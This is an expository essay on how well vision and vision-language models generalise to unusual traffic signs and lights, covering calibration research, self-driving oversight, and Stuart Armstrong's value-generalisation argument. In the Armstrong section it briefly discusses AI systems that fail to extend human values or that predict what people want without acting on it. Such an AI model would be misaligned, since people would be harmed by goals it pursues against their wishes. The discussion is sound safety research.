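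In *SignReasoner*, Wang, Lin and Zhao (2026) taught ordinary vision-language models to break complicated Chinese signs down into functional parts. One example is a panel showing six lanes with different arrows and a bus lane that applies only at certain hours. The four kinds of part give directions, describe lanes, state other rules or warnings, and announce roadworks. Each kind has its own list of details to fill in, such as the permitted turn for each lane.

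Wang and colleagues train a model to describe the sign in words and then list its parts. After a round of training, the model writes better descriptions, which they use to train the original model again. In the last stage, the model gets a higher reward the fewer changes its list needs to match the correct one. Lanes have to be in the right order from left to right, but the order of most other parts doesn't matter.

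The test had 195 signs. A person marked a model's description as correct only if it covered every element of the sign and its purpose.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pangu-MM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48% | 54% |
| 5,000 signs with written descriptions | 58% | 71% |
| 726 signs divided into functional parts | 73% | 79% |
| The same, with the reward stage | 73% | 80% |

Training on signs divided into parts helped more than training on plain descriptions, even though it used about a seventh as many signs. Both trained models, with about 7 billion parameters each, also scored higher than a 78-billion-parameter model without this training, which scored 68%. Some of the advantage of dividing signs into parts may come from the choice of signs, since Wang and colleagues picked the 726 signs for variety, and each had more detailed labels.

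The gains look even larger when a program checks the list of parts instead of the description, with Qwen's score rising from 38% to 84%. But part of that gain is just skill at the format, because the untrained models had never practised writing such lists and the program marks any answer it cannot parse as wrong. The published scores also don't separate familiar combinations of parts from new ones, so they can't show whether the models had learned something like a grammar of signs.

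*SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies road signs by looking up written descriptions, without training the models it uses. A vision-language model first described each of the 303 regulatory signs in Ohio's official manual, with placeholders for details that vary, so a speed limit of 50 became "a two-digit number". To identify a sign on the road, the system describes it in the same way, finds the five most similar descriptions in its collection, and has a language model choose among them.

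The system identified 95.6% of the manual's pictures and 82.5% of 181 signs filmed from a car. When Zhu and colleagues showed the manual's pictures to two leading models and asked directly which sign each picture showed, both models got less than 10% right.

That large difference is weak evidence about common sense, because the correct answer was an official code, such as R2-1 for a speed limit, which few human drivers could supply without the manual either. The descriptions in the collection also came from the same pictures used in the first test. The result for filmed signs is better evidence, and it shows where looking things up stops helping. The right sign was among the five candidates 96% of the time, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing between similar signs from an imperfect description.

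This design lets an engineer add a new sign just by writing a description, much as a driver can learn what a flashing yellow arrow means from a line of text beside it. But it is slow, taking four seconds on average, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 55 metres, and 32 seconds at worst. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for checking recorded footage.

Both systems improved a great deal, as the hypothesis predicts. But neither study tested people on the same signs, so we can't tell how much the rules narrowed the gap between the systems and people.

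A supplied rule also does harm where it is false. Suppose a detector gives a 90% probability that the red lamp is lit and, separately, a 90% probability that the amber lamp is lit. Without a rule, it would give an 81% probability that both are lit. A rule that exactly one lamp is lit at a time excludes that answer and makes red and amber equally likely. That uncertainty is sensible if the detector has mistaken a reflection for a lit lamp. But in Germany, where red and amber together mean that green is coming, the rule excludes the right answer. A person might make the same mistake on their first day there, but they could learn what the signal meant by watching the other cars.

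Learning a rule doesn't guarantee applying it, either. Modern vision-language models were trained on text that says many times that red means stop, and that also explains what a leg is. Yet the models that Vo and colleagues tested still counted four legs on a five-legged dog, an error that can't have come from lacking the definition of a leg.

### Armstrong's argument about a hidden human ability

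Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that machine-learning systems fall short because they lack the ability to carry concepts over into new circumstances. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gave the example of energy. Physicists' concept of energy changed somewhat with the theory of relativity, but the new concept was clearly continuous with the old one.

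In 2026 Armstrong gave the ability a broader name, "strong generalisation". It includes noticing that something is out of place, working out which concepts apply, and keeping track of a goal while circumstances change. He thinks people do most of this without being aware of it, which would explain why nobody has managed to program it and why people don't notice when a fluent machine lacks it. When a language model makes a silly mistake, they take it for a small fault that the next version will fix, but Armstrong thinks the model could never have done the task reliably.

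Armstrong divides the process into steps. With the traffic lights on the lorry, a driver first notices that something doesn't fit, since traffic lights don't normally travel along a motorway. The driver then finds the concept that does fit, cargo, and finally weighs up what follows and drives on. Armstrong thinks language models are good at the last step, weighing concepts that someone has already picked out, but poor at noticing the misfit and choosing the concepts.

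This differs from the hypothesis about common-sense rules. A rule such as "red means stop" belongs to the last step, and more rules would not help a machine that can't detect when a rule no longer applies. If Armstrong is right, systems like SignReasoner should keep improving on the kinds of sign their designers thought of but still fail on other kinds.

Armstrong's own demonstration is a trick question based on the story in which Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes produced a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 about a scientist who defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this one is small, pale and a bit stupid, and so not a real human. The model's reply defended the fellow's humanity. It even mentioned Plato and the chicken, but it did not mention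 the possibility that the fellow was a chicken.

One answer to one misleading question is weak evidence, and Armstrong reports no human answers for comparison. Many people would probably be misled too. The reply is interesting mainly because the model had the relevant fact available and didn't apply it, as also happened with the five-legged dog.

### Why he thinks safe AI depends on it

Armstrong's main concern is values. An AI system can test its beliefs about the world against the world and drop concepts that prove useless, but it has no such test for what people want. When its picture of the world changes, a system told to prevent human suffering must keep the concept of suffering and work out what it now covers. He calls this "value generalisation", which means correctly extending human values to situations that neither the AI nor people have met before. *Value generalisation theory of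 change* argues that most ways AI could go wrong are failures to do this, and that one cannot split the problem into easier ones without solving it.

In a sequel of 31 August, Armstrong (2026, *Value generalisation Theory of Change*) adds that a system may correctly predict what people would want and still not act on it. He therefore wants to build the ability to extend values into a system's goals from the start, instead of hoping that larger models will acquire it. He accepts that this research is dangerous, because a method for extending values would almost certainly make AI more capable in other ways. He would still rather do the work early, while the systems are weak enough to control. He says that his plan doesn't depend on current models lacking the ability, and that the work becomes more urgent if they have it.

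Even if safe AI must extend human values to new situations, it doesn't follow that this takes a special mechanism that today's networks lack. Whether it does depends on how well those networks generalise, and the evidence on that is mixed. Li and colleagues' results on rare distortions count against Armstrong's account, while the failures on slightly altered objects fit it better.

### Replies to Armstrong

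One critic replied that language models learn human values, and human ways of applying them, from an enormous amount of human writing. If so, a model's values should extend about as far as people's do, and the model should become unsure roughly where people would, unless later training spoils this. The reply is strongest for moral questions that people have written about at length, and weaker for perception, where Armstrong locates the first steps, because people seldom write down how they notice that something looks wrong.

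Another objection was that someone who sees Diogenes hold up a plucked chicken gets a lot of visual detail, whereas the model got a few words chosen to mislead it. The critic added that human brains are neural networks too, so the difference may lie in the information they receive rather than in some special mechanism. Armstrong agreed that a model with a good description of the scene could solve this particular puzzle, but he expects descriptions to fail in other cases. The objection has some force when applied to traffic lights. A camera does provide the visual detail, so if a model still misread an inverted light, a misleading description could not explain the error.

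A more sympathetic reader thought that language models generalise less well than people, but that critics exaggerate the difference. This reader suggested household robots as a better test than most benchmarks, because people at home constantly create new situations and there is less training data. The reader also pointed out that an AI could become good at generalising facts but not values. Armstrong agreed, and said this was the problem he wants to solve.

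### Self-driving cars as a test case

Armstrong supported his side of the discussion by claiming that fully autonomous cars don't exist, mainly because their AI can't generalise consistently to new situations, and that self-driving cars therefore still need human oversight.

The first part is literally wrong, since Waymo's taxis already run without a driver. The claim about oversight is closer to the truth, because the cars do ask remote workers for help. But only about 70 workers are on duty for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every forty or so, so they can answer occasional questions but can't supervise the driving.

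Poor generalisation is also probably not always the main problem. In the San Francisco blackout and the January school-bus case, the weak point seems to have been the remote help. Armstrong's account better fits the recall over junctions where police officers direct traffic, because the cars there had to recognise that an ordinary red light no longer applied.

Armstrong remarked that both sides can take the same evidence as confirmation. After the blackout, for example, Waymo added an instruction to tell its cars when a region has lost power. Someone who expects steady progress will see one more problem solved. Armstrong would presumably reply that people noticed what was unusual about that evening and wrote the instruction, and that the cars will need people again for the next surprise.

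## Does knowing when one is unsure explain the difference?

A driver who can't make sense of a traffic light can still avoid a crash by braking. So people might cope better than networks with unfamiliar lights even if they are no better at reading them, as long as they notice when they are unsure and act on it. This would explain the difference only if people's confidence fell when they were likely to be wrong while networks' confidence stayed high.

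### Measuring confidence

A network is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured how far networks fall short of this with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

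ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. As an invented example, a network reads 100 traffic lights:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
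| 98% | 50 | 47 | 94% | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07, so confidence and accuracy differ by 7 percentage points on average. Because the ECE is an average, rare lights barely affect it. If one light in 1,000 is inverted and the network misreads it with complete confidence, the ECE rises by about 0.001.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful either. A network that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which lights it has misread. Researchers also use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. A car needs a high AUROC to separate likely misreadings from correct ones, and good calibration to set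 the confidence level below which it should stop.

### Why confidence can rise on unfamiliar inputs

The classifier with a colour cue and a position cue can become more confident as an input moves further from its training data. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, it gives a standard red light a score of 5, which means 99.3% confidence. If a light is twice as bright as any in the training set, and this doubles both cues, the score rises to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%.

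Many image networks share this property. They consist largely of units that add up weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Far enough from the training data, in almost any direction, such a network's scores change at constant rates, so one category's score usually rises further and further above the others and its probability approaches 100%.

Longer training can also inflate confidence. Guo and colleagues point out that a network that already classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly can still reduce its measured error by becoming more confident. If further training doubled the classifier's weights to 1 and 3, its confidence in standard lights would rise to 99.995%, and its confidence when misreading an inverted red light as green would rise from 98% to 99.97%.

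Fog, by contrast, would lower this classifier's confidence. If it shrank both cues to a tenth of their usual size, the score would be 0.5 and the confidence only 62%. The classifier's confidence would be suitably low for a degraded image but far too high for an altered object. Real networks are sometimes too confident about degraded images as well, but the example is a reason not to assume that a network with suitably low confidence in fog will also have low confidence when a light is inverted.

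### Calibration under shift

Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on small photographs in 100 categories. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate but much too confident.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides a network's scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on pictures kept out of training. With T = 2, the confidence of the classifier with doubled weights would return to 99.3% on standard lights and 98% on inverted ones. Scaling would not change the classifier's answers, and no single value of T could give it high confidence on standard lights and low confidence on inverted ones. The method also assumes that later pictures come from the same distribution as the ones used to choose T.

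In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed that networks' estimates of their own uncertainty get worse as pictures become less like the training data. Newer networks behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three older and three newer image networks on ImageNet and on 97 altered or harder versions of it. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the newer networks were not confident enough. For example, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an error of 0.038.

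As noise, blur and other distortions grew stronger, the older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the newer ones' ECE fell. Some of that improvement is luck, because an underconfident network can become better calibrated just by becoming less accurate. If its confidence stays at 80% while its accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, it becomes perfectly calibrated.

Correcting underconfidence can therefore make calibration worse on distorted pictures. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary pictures from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, another of the newer networks, it raised the ECE by 0.018 on strongly distorted pictures and by 0.034 on the most distorted ones. Presumably, EVA's lower confidence before the correction was closer to its reduced accuracy on those pictures.

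Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied shifts that arise naturally, such as a new hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in a new place. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. The best-calibrated models started from a large, broadly trained model instead of from scratch, and averaging the answers of several networks helped further. For single networks, including some unrelated pictures when adjusting the confidence also helped. Improving calibration on shifted pictures often worsened it on familiar ones, so a car company might have to accept more needless stops at ordinary lights.

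### Detecting the unfamiliar input itself

Engineers can also add a separate check on whether an input resembles the training data. Every training light for the two-cue classifier had cues of (1, 3) or (−1, −3), so a simple distance check would flag an inverted red light, which has (1, −3). The check is much harder with real pictures, because a new background or an odd shadow can also put an ordinary light far from the training examples.

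The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence and treats low confidence as a warning. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues exposed a weakness in this approach by making "fooling images", which contain nothing a person can recognise but which networks classify with high confidence. According to *OODBench*, research has since shifted from spotting new categories towards predicting which answers are wrong, but few studies have examined how vision-language models handle unfamiliar inputs.

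Detectors that do well on photographs may also fail when the change is small and important. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a program must fetch a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program ran past the coin to the end. They then let the program hand over to a mentor when it seemed unsure. Two elaborate detection methods did no better than asking for help at random. It worked better, though only moderately well, to ask whenever the program's confidence in its next move fell below a threshold. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors usually face, and the same could be true of a green lamp at the top of a traffic light.

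Tesla's cars have a detector that is supposed to detect degraded camera images and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. An updated detector might have made a difference in three of the nine, according to Tesla's analysis. Like other collections of incidents, these reports don't give a failure rate.

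### Vision-language models

Engineers can measure a vision-language model's confidence by asking it to state a number or by reading the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two measures on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers, and degraded the photographs in six ways, including blur, glare and low light.

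The small model Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence of 87% to 90% under every condition. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 22% in the darkest pictures, slightly worse than random guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%. Its word probabilities usually distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. In the darkest pictures, however, these probabilities also stayed high and were little better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

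In a second study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), Ferdous added a version with 7 billion parameters. He also compressed models to 4 bits per parameter, a common way to save memory.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2 billion, compressed | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion, compressed | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

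Compression barely reduced the small model's accuracy but made its word probabilities much worse. A low ECE can be misleading. The uncompressed small model's stated confidence had an ECE of just 0.011 but was almost useless for finding errors.

Ferdous then set a threshold for each compressed model so that it would answer 90% of the clear pictures, and used the same threshold for the degraded ones. Under strong glare, the small model still answered 65% of the pictures and got 12% of the whole set wrong. The larger model answered 44% of the pictures under strong glare and 39% of the darkest ones, with no errors in either case. Like a careful driver, it deferred more often as the view got worse.

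These studies are small, and the collapse in accuracy on dark pictures is less certain than it seems. On the darkest pictures, the uncompressed small model scored 60% in the second study but 22% in the first, although both used the same model, type of photograph and darkness settings. Differences in the prompts or the scoring may explain the gap. The models date from 2024 and are tiny by current standards. Ferdous also cites a 2025 test in which three leading commercial models of the time stayed overconfident as noise and blur increased.

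Adapting a model to a narrow task can make its confidence less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's confidence matches its accuracy well before adaptation, but that a popular method of adapting it leaves it underconfident on the categories used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on human feedback also worsened the calibration of the language model GPT-4, possibly because such training tends to reward confident replies.

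### How well people judge their own answers

People are not especially well calibrated either. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. For example, someone who is about 75% sure of every answer will be 15 points overconfident on questions they get right 60% of the time and 15 points underconfident on questions they get right 90% of the time. Hekler and colleagues' newer networks showed a similar pattern, being underconfident on ordinary pictures and in some cases slightly overconfident on the hardest ones. In people, some of the effect may come from the method, because counting questions as hard when many people got them wrong selects questions that misled people.

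*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* reports that decades of research have found a general bias towards overconfidence in most domains. However, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite work in which people showed little overall overconfidence on questions with two possible answers but a great deal when they had to give a numerical range. A driver's choice between stopping and going is closer to a question with two possible answers.

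*Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) concludes that people often know they have made a mistake before anyone tells them, and that their confidence rises and falls with their performance. Noticing a mistake is useful on the road, where a driver who has misread a light often still has a second or two to brake.

Human confidence can also be misplaced in the same way as a network's. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* found that three networks, like people, became more confident when the signal in a picture was stronger, even though the researchers kept accuracy the same. A bright, clear lamp might therefore make both a driver and a network more certain of an answer that is no more likely to be right.

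### Confidence on the same pictures

A direct comparison requires people and networks to rate their confidence on the same images. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people sort 4,800 noisy pictures into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks classified the same pictures and gave a probability for each category. People were more accurate when they felt more confident.

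The researchers then combined one person's answer with one network's, with and without using their confidence. The gain in accuracy shows how useful each side's confidence was.

| Confidence used | Accuracy with least noise | Accuracy with most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| The person's | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| The network's | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Both | 92.7% | 72.2% |

The networks' confidence helped more than people's at both levels of noise. But the comparison favours the networks, since each gave 16 probabilities per picture and each person gave only one of three ratings. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed some of the same data with a different method and found that teams of people and networks did just as well when the method ignored confidence. The benefit of using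 confidence therefore depends partly on how one combines the answers.

People and networks are also unsure about different pictures. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) used the same collection of noisy pictures and measured human uncertainty by how much people's answers varied. Its correlation with networks' uncertainty was at most 0.35, so one accounts for at most about 12% of the variation in the other. Each picture had only about four to six human answers, which makes the measure of human uncertainty rough and lowers the correlation. But the correlation was even lower, at most 0.24, on another collection with fifty answers per picture.

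The pictures that Reznik and colleagues made to make robust networks disagree are closer to altered objects. People rated each of their answers as certain, hesitating or guessing. Their certain answers matched the majority of the other people's answers about 93% of the time, compared with about 86% for all answers. The networks matched those certain answers only about half the time, although in a published selection of the pictures they gave their own choice an average probability of 99% against the alternative. People's confidence predicted what other people saw better than the networks' confidence did, but this result doesn't measure calibration because the pictures have no correct answer.

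So we can't say whether people or machine-learning systems are better at knowing when they are unsure. People in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment gave their confidence as ratings such as "high", not as percentages, so there is no ECE for them. On noisy photographs, the networks' confidence was at least as useful as people's. The small vision-language models' stated confidence was worse than people's usually is, though nobody tested people on the same darkened pictures. There are no figures for people or machines on altered traffic lights.

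### When to stop

How sure a driver or a car needs to be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the light is green, R the cost of entering on red and S the cost of a needless stop. Going has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, and stopping has an expected cost of p × S. Going is the better choice when

p > R / (R + S)

If entering on red is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, R is 1,000, S is 1 and the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

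At a threshold this high, small errors in confidence can cause large losses. Suppose a network assigns a 99.95% probability to green for a certain kind of unusual light, but only 97% of these lights are green. Using the network's probability, the expected loss is 0.5 for going and about 1 for stopping, so the car goes. The true expected loss is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 for going and 0.97 for stopping. Over 1,000 such lights, the car would enter on red about 30 times, and its total loss would be about 31 times that of always stopping.

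The threshold alone would not protect a car from the misread inverted light. With its original weights, the two-cue classifier's confidence that a standard green light is green is only 99.3%, which is below the threshold, so the car would stop at every green light. With doubled weights, the car drives normally, but the classifier's 99.97% confidence that an inverted red light is green is also above the threshold.

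Proving that a network is reliable enough is also hard. If a network makes no errors on n independent lights, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is right 99.9% of the time would therefore take about 3,000 unusual lights without an error. Ferdous's larger model made no errors on 39 of the darkest pictures, which is still consistent with an error rate of about 7%.

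The consequences of an error vary with the situation. With a lorry close behind, a sudden stop could be dangerous. If that raises S to 100, the threshold drops to about 91%. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) notes that what looks like overconfidence or underconfidence in people may be the best strategy given the consequences of errors. A driver who treats a doubtful green light as red may have judged the probability correctly but not want to take the risk.

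Drivers can also slow down and look again. If slowing down carries a penalty of 0.1 and the closer look settles the question, it is better than both going (30) and stopping (0.97) in the example above. The penalty is small because slowing down puts off the decision until the driver knows more.

### Vance's argument about human reliability

In 2022 Alyssa Vance, who had worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, argued in *Humans are very reliable agents* that people are far more reliable than machine-learning models. She wrote that benchmarks measure a model's average performance, while driving requires it to match people's worst-case performance. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. The best comparable figure she had for a model was 99.997% reliability on a text-generation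 task, or one failure in about 33,000. She put the difference at around five orders of magnitude.

Vance called her numbers rough estimates, open to quibbles, but was confident that any version of the calculation would show people to be many orders of magnitude more reliable. A more basic problem is that she compares deaths with mistakes. Most wrong decisions on the road do no harm, and drivers can correct many of them with the next decision, as a commenter pointed out. In an invented example, a driver wrongly enters on red at one light in 10,000. If there is cross traffic one time in ten, the other driver fails to avoid the crash one time in ten, and one crash in 100 is fatal, the result is one death per 100 million lights. A driver who is 99.99% reliable at lights, slightly worse than Vance's text model, would then look 99.999999% reliable by her method.

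The death rate is also low partly because engineers design roads and cars so that mistakes seldom kill, and because people have shaped driving around the mistakes that people make. But the rate includes deaths caused by drunk and tired drivers, so a sober, alert driver is safer than Vance's figure suggests. Another commenter noted that the handwritten-digit test, Vance's example of models levelling off at 99.9%, contains ambiguous and mislabelled digits, so some of the remaining errors may be faults in the test.

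Her argument was partly meant to explain why progress on self-driving cars seemed to have stalled. That part is out of date now that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That distance is still too short to compare death rates precisely, since human driving would cause only about three deaths over it at the rate Vance used. Waymo's record also depends on maps, sensors, rules and remote helpers, so it doesn't show that a network on its own is as reliable as a person.

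One commenter agreed that people are good at avoiding disaster but gave a different reason. The commenter wrote that people are probably worse than networks at classifying images when they have less than a second to look. They stay safe, on this account, because they act conservatively when something is unfamiliar, for instance by slowing down. The later laboratory results fit the claim about classification fairly well for degraded images, where the best networks now match or beat people. Nobody has tested the claim about caution on unusual traffic lights.

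The same commenter thought that existing networks could become extremely reliable at reading digits by answering "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2%. This works only if the network has low confidence in the answers it gets wrong. Ferdous's larger model nearly met this condition on food photographs, where almost all of its most confident 80% of answers were right. The two-cue classifier would fail, because it is less confident about a horizontal light, which it reads correctly, than about an inverted one, which it misreads.

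### The limits of asking for help

Plaut argues that because nobody can supervise every machine all the time, systems should ask for help when they are unsure and act cautiously until it arrives. He accepts that this becomes impractical if too many machines share one supervisor, and that people may answer too slowly.

Helpers also make mistakes, as the remote worker did in the Austin school-bus case. Suppose a helper wrongly approves 1% of the red lights that cars ask about. If 3% of the doubtful lights are red, the expected loss per request is 0.03 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.3, plus the loss from waiting. That is much better than going without asking, but if the wait adds 0.7 or more, the car would do better to treat the light as red.

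A sudden surge in requests is harder to plan for, and Waymo blamed one for the delays in San Francisco. Cars that run the same software tend to become unsure at the same moment for the same reason, so their requests can arrive together. Ten helpers who each take 30 seconds per answer can handle 20 requests a minute between them. If five requests a minute come in on a normal day, nobody waits long. If a blackout raises this to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait 15 minutes.

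Each human driver slows down, looks at the other cars and decides alone, without waiting in a shared queue. This is less consistent, but it still works when thousands of drivers are unsure at once. A self-driving car can do something similar with a fallback rule, such as treating every dark traffic light as a four-way stop.

### How much could caution explain?

A misreading does harm only if the driver or car acts on it, so the rate of dangerous errors is the share of lights misread multiplied by the share of misreadings acted on. Suppose people misread 5% of unusual lights and act on a tenth of those misreadings, while a network misreads 20% and acts on half. People then make a dangerous error at 0.5% of the lights and the network at 10%, or 20 times as many. The network misreads four times as many lights and, being less cautious, acts on five times the share of its misreadings. If both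 misread the same share of lights, the whole difference would come from caution.

Caution explains none of the human advantage in most of the laboratory comparisons, because people and networks had to answer every time. On the reversed road signs, people were right about 97% of the time and the network about 13%. If the network had been able to defer on every sign it misread, it would have deferred on about 87% of them, which would have replaced errors with delays but produced no more right answers. Caution probably explains more of the difference where networks already identify images as accurately as people do, as the best ones now do on many degraded images.

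People also sometimes fail to be cautious when they should be. In the simulator test of the flashing yellow arrow, about 18% of drivers turned across oncoming traffic the first time they saw the signal. They may not have felt unsure, because yellow already meant something to them. People's doubt and a network's uncertainty estimates both seem least reliable when an unfamiliar signal resembles a familiar one with a different meaning.

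No study has measured both how often people and cars misread the same unusual lights and how often they act on the misreading. Drivers' speed would be useful evidence, because drivers who brake early show doubt without having to rate it. But the driver studies described earlier mainly recorded whether people went, waited or gave the right answer.
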